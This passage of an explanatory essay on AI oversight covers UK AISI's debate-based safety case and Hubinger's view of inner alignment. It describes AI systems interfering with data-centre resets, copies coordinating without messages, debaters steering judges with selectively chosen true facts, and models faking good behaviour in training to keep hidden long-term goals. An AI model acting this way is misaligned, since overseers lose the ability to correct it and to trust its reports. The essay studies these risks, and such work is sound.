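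If errors aren't independent, an average error rate of one in 1,000 is also compatible with 99 flawless runs and one run containing 100 bad actions. A developer therefore has to limit the number of errors in each run and make sure that errors can't build up from one run to the next. Resetting the data centre is supposed to prevent that build-up, but UK AISI acknowledges that a system might interfere with the reset. Copies of one model might also coordinate without exchanging messages, because they reason alike. Isolation can fail in more ordinary ways too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had been using a shared message board.

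UK AISI thinks its data centre could plausibly count as low-stakes if the agent isn't extremely superhuman, but it doesn't expect this to be true of the most dangerous systems. For high-stakes settings, it suggests debating possible actions before the agent takes one, and generating many candidates to choose from. This could lower the error rate at the moment of decision, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem because one remaining error could still be enough to cause serious harm.

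### What can debaters do with true statements?

A correct verdict doesn't determine what else the judge comes to believe. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can usually reach the same correct verdict in many ways, by choosing which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order.

Suppose a debater has 12 true facts showing that the report on quantitative easing is sound, and any four would persuade the official. The debater can choose the four in 495 ways, and could pick four that also make one central bank look unusually competent. The official would correctly approve the report and might also leave with a higher opinion of that bank, though nobody had debated its competence. The opponent has little reason to object, because the facts are true and challenging them wouldn't change the verdict.

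Holland and colleagues distinguish a debater's task objective, such as winning, from a latent objective, which is some other effect it pursues through the conversation. A debater can pursue the latent objective as long as it still does well enough at the task. They show mathematically that doubly-efficient debate allows this, and that small effects can add up over many rounds. They also propose a consistency check across rounds, which limits the debater's freedom but gives the judge more work.

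This result comes from a mathematical model, and no experiment has yet shown that AI debaters develop such objectives or that they sway human judges in this way. It is still relevant to the safety case. UK AISI notes that a paper could contain true but subtly misleading claims, and that debating questions like "are there untrue claims in this paper?" might not catch them. Debating each action while the agent prepares the paper would help somewhat, but harm that builds up from many individually innocent choices would need another method.

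The risk is greater for the copy that talks to staff. Suppose it recommends ten sound research directions a month but consistently leaves out equally sound work that would make AI systems easier to inspect. A judge asked whether each recommendation is good will correctly say yes every time. Someone would have to ask what is missing from the whole set to notice the pattern.

### Why good behaviour doesn't prove good aims

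Rewards depend on what a model does, so two models that do the same things for different reasons receive the same rewards. One might correct the double-counted country on page 61 because it aims to write accurate reports, and another because it expects the official to check and aims only to get through training. If they also behave identically in every other case the judge sees, no verdict can distinguish them. An operator who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of having the second model should still think so after a million correct verdicts.

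In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment, which he uses to mean the problem of overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, from inner alignment, the problem of making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. A judge whose verdicts were always correct would solve outer alignment but leave much of inner alignment unsolved.

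Researchers have already seen models behave well in training for the wrong reasons, but Hubinger worries most about training AI systems on long tasks, such as running a business for years, which developers had hardly begun to do when he wrote. A system learning to run a business will do better if it gathers money and influence, and enough of this training could produce an agent with long-term goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to behave well until training ended, so that its goals survived. From then on its rewards would be as good as an honest model's, so training would put no pressure on its goals, and they could drift anywhere. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this source at 20% to 25%, and almost two years later he still considered it the most serious threat.

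He is less worried about other routes. He lowered his estimate of the chance of misalignment from pre-training alone, in which a model learns to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%. He also thinks that most current models are fairly well aligned. But he argues that this is weak evidence about harder cases, because the misaligned models found so far have been easy to recognise.

The safety case avoids much of this problem because it doesn't require the agent to have good aims. It relies on the operator to keep checking and correcting the agent and to limit what it can do, and it assumes the worst about the errors that remain. This works only while the stakes are low. When a single action is irreversible, the operator can't correct it afterwards and has to know in advance how the agent will behave in a situation it hasn't met before. UK AISI argues that a proven limit on the error rate should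 still be substantial evidence that a model isn't badly misaligned, and that people may be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones, but it says it is far from confident in these hopes.

For this reason, Hubinger wants researchers to look inside models as well as at their outputs. He argues that a more capable model will be better at pretending to behave well during a test, but won't necessarily be better at doing so without thinking about pretending. He also recommends deliberately building models with known faults, so that researchers can find out whether a training method removes a fault or only its visible signs. They can't do this with a model whose aims nobody knows.

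### How hard is it to oversee something smarter?

If people can read a record of what a model did and recognise a problem, they have ground truth, meaning a reliable answer to compare against. They can change the training and check whether the problem has gone. According to Hubinger's post, overseeing a smarter system is hard because this process stops working. The system's actions may be too complicated to follow and its mistakes too subtle to notice, so nobody can tell whether a change to the training worked.

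Hubinger thought that developers had not yet reached this point in November 2025. People could still understand long records, though they sometimes needed AI help because there was so much to read. The same was true of the later investigation at OpenAI. Jan Leike, the lead author of the recursive reward modelling proposal, similarly said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that alignment research was still "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Success so far is therefore weak evidence about the hard case, although failure would have been strong evidence.

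*Alignment is not solved* describes a research team that focused its scalable oversight work on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and made little progress. The team wasn't sure why, but its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had labels don't benefit from reasoning. If that is right, the slow progress may be due as much to a lack of suitable test tasks as to a weakness in the methods.

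In August 2026, Geoffrey Irving and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. Irving co-wrote both the original debate proposal and the safety case, and is now chief scientist of the organisation Resolution. Yudkowsky is one of the best-known critics of attempts to build superintelligence. According to *Transcript*, published by gustaf (2026), they began by naming beliefs they expected the other to reject, and the listener raised a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Irving held his hand high when Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the alignment of superintelligent systems, was "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors".

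*The Problem*, by Yudkowsky, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), argues that AI progress won't stop at human level, that a superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. It concludes that building such a system with anything like current understanding would probably lead to human extinction, and it calls for governments to prevent it. If the paper is right about goals, better verdicts on a model's answers address the wrong part of the problem, because a system with the wrong goals could give correct answers for as long as that served its purposes.

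In the safety case, Irving and his co-authors give a partial answer by assuming an agent that is only slightly superhuman, in a setting where it can do limited harm. They don't claim that debate can make an arbitrarily powerful system safe, but the agent they assume could help align its more dangerous successors. Carlsmith sets a similarly modest goal for automated researchers.

If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence and Irving is right about the research agent, the plan depends on whether the agent helps find a solution before someone builds the more dangerous system. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that using AI to solve alignment means applying untried methods to a problem of unknown difficulty, when failure could kill everyone. The plan may well work if alignment turns out to be easy, but an agent that can do two weeks of reliable research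 in 12 hours may still not be enough if it is very hard.

Hubinger takes a position between the two. He calls it "a very good plan" to use the best available models for alignment research, but gives several reasons why people can't leave the hard parts to them. An AI that does this research has to be aligned, which may require solving some of those parts first. People who haven't worked on a problem won't know what to ask for or how to judge the result. The shift to automated research will also be gradual, so humans may still be doing much of the work when the hard problems arrive. Finally, companies in a race may leave too little time at the end.

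### Can partial success make things worse?

Oversight that works in most cases may give a developer the confidence to use a system in cases where the oversight doesn't work. Suppose a new AI system would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster without oversight, and a 4% chance with it. A developer who would otherwise have released one system now releases three. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 11.5%, slightly higher than the 10% chance from releasing one system without oversight.

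The same thing can happen without any extra releases. A developer might see a year of correct verdicts on research advice and then let the agent change live systems by itself. That record would be accurate, but it would come from a low-stakes setting, and the new setting is high-stakes. Overconfident safety assessments could encourage this. In his interview with Patel, Christiano said risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to recognise when things are starting to go wrong and respond appropriately.

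Defenders of the research can reply that developers will build stronger models whether or not oversight improves. If the developer in the example was going to release three systems anyway, oversight reduces the chance of a disaster from about 27% to 11.5%. Some companies also plan to rely on AI systems to solve alignment. UK AISI argues that scalable oversight could become part of how those systems do the work, and that what researchers learn from developing it will help people evaluate the solutions the systems propose.

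The value of partial oversight therefore depends on how much it changes what developers are willing to do. A written safety case can limit false assurance if developers and regulators take its premises seriously, because it ties the conclusion to a particular setting. If an agent is later allowed to act outside the data centre, the safety case no longer holds, however good the agent's record. UK AISI concludes that the outlined argument is not strong with current techniques, and suggests combining it with independent evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour and studies of its internals.
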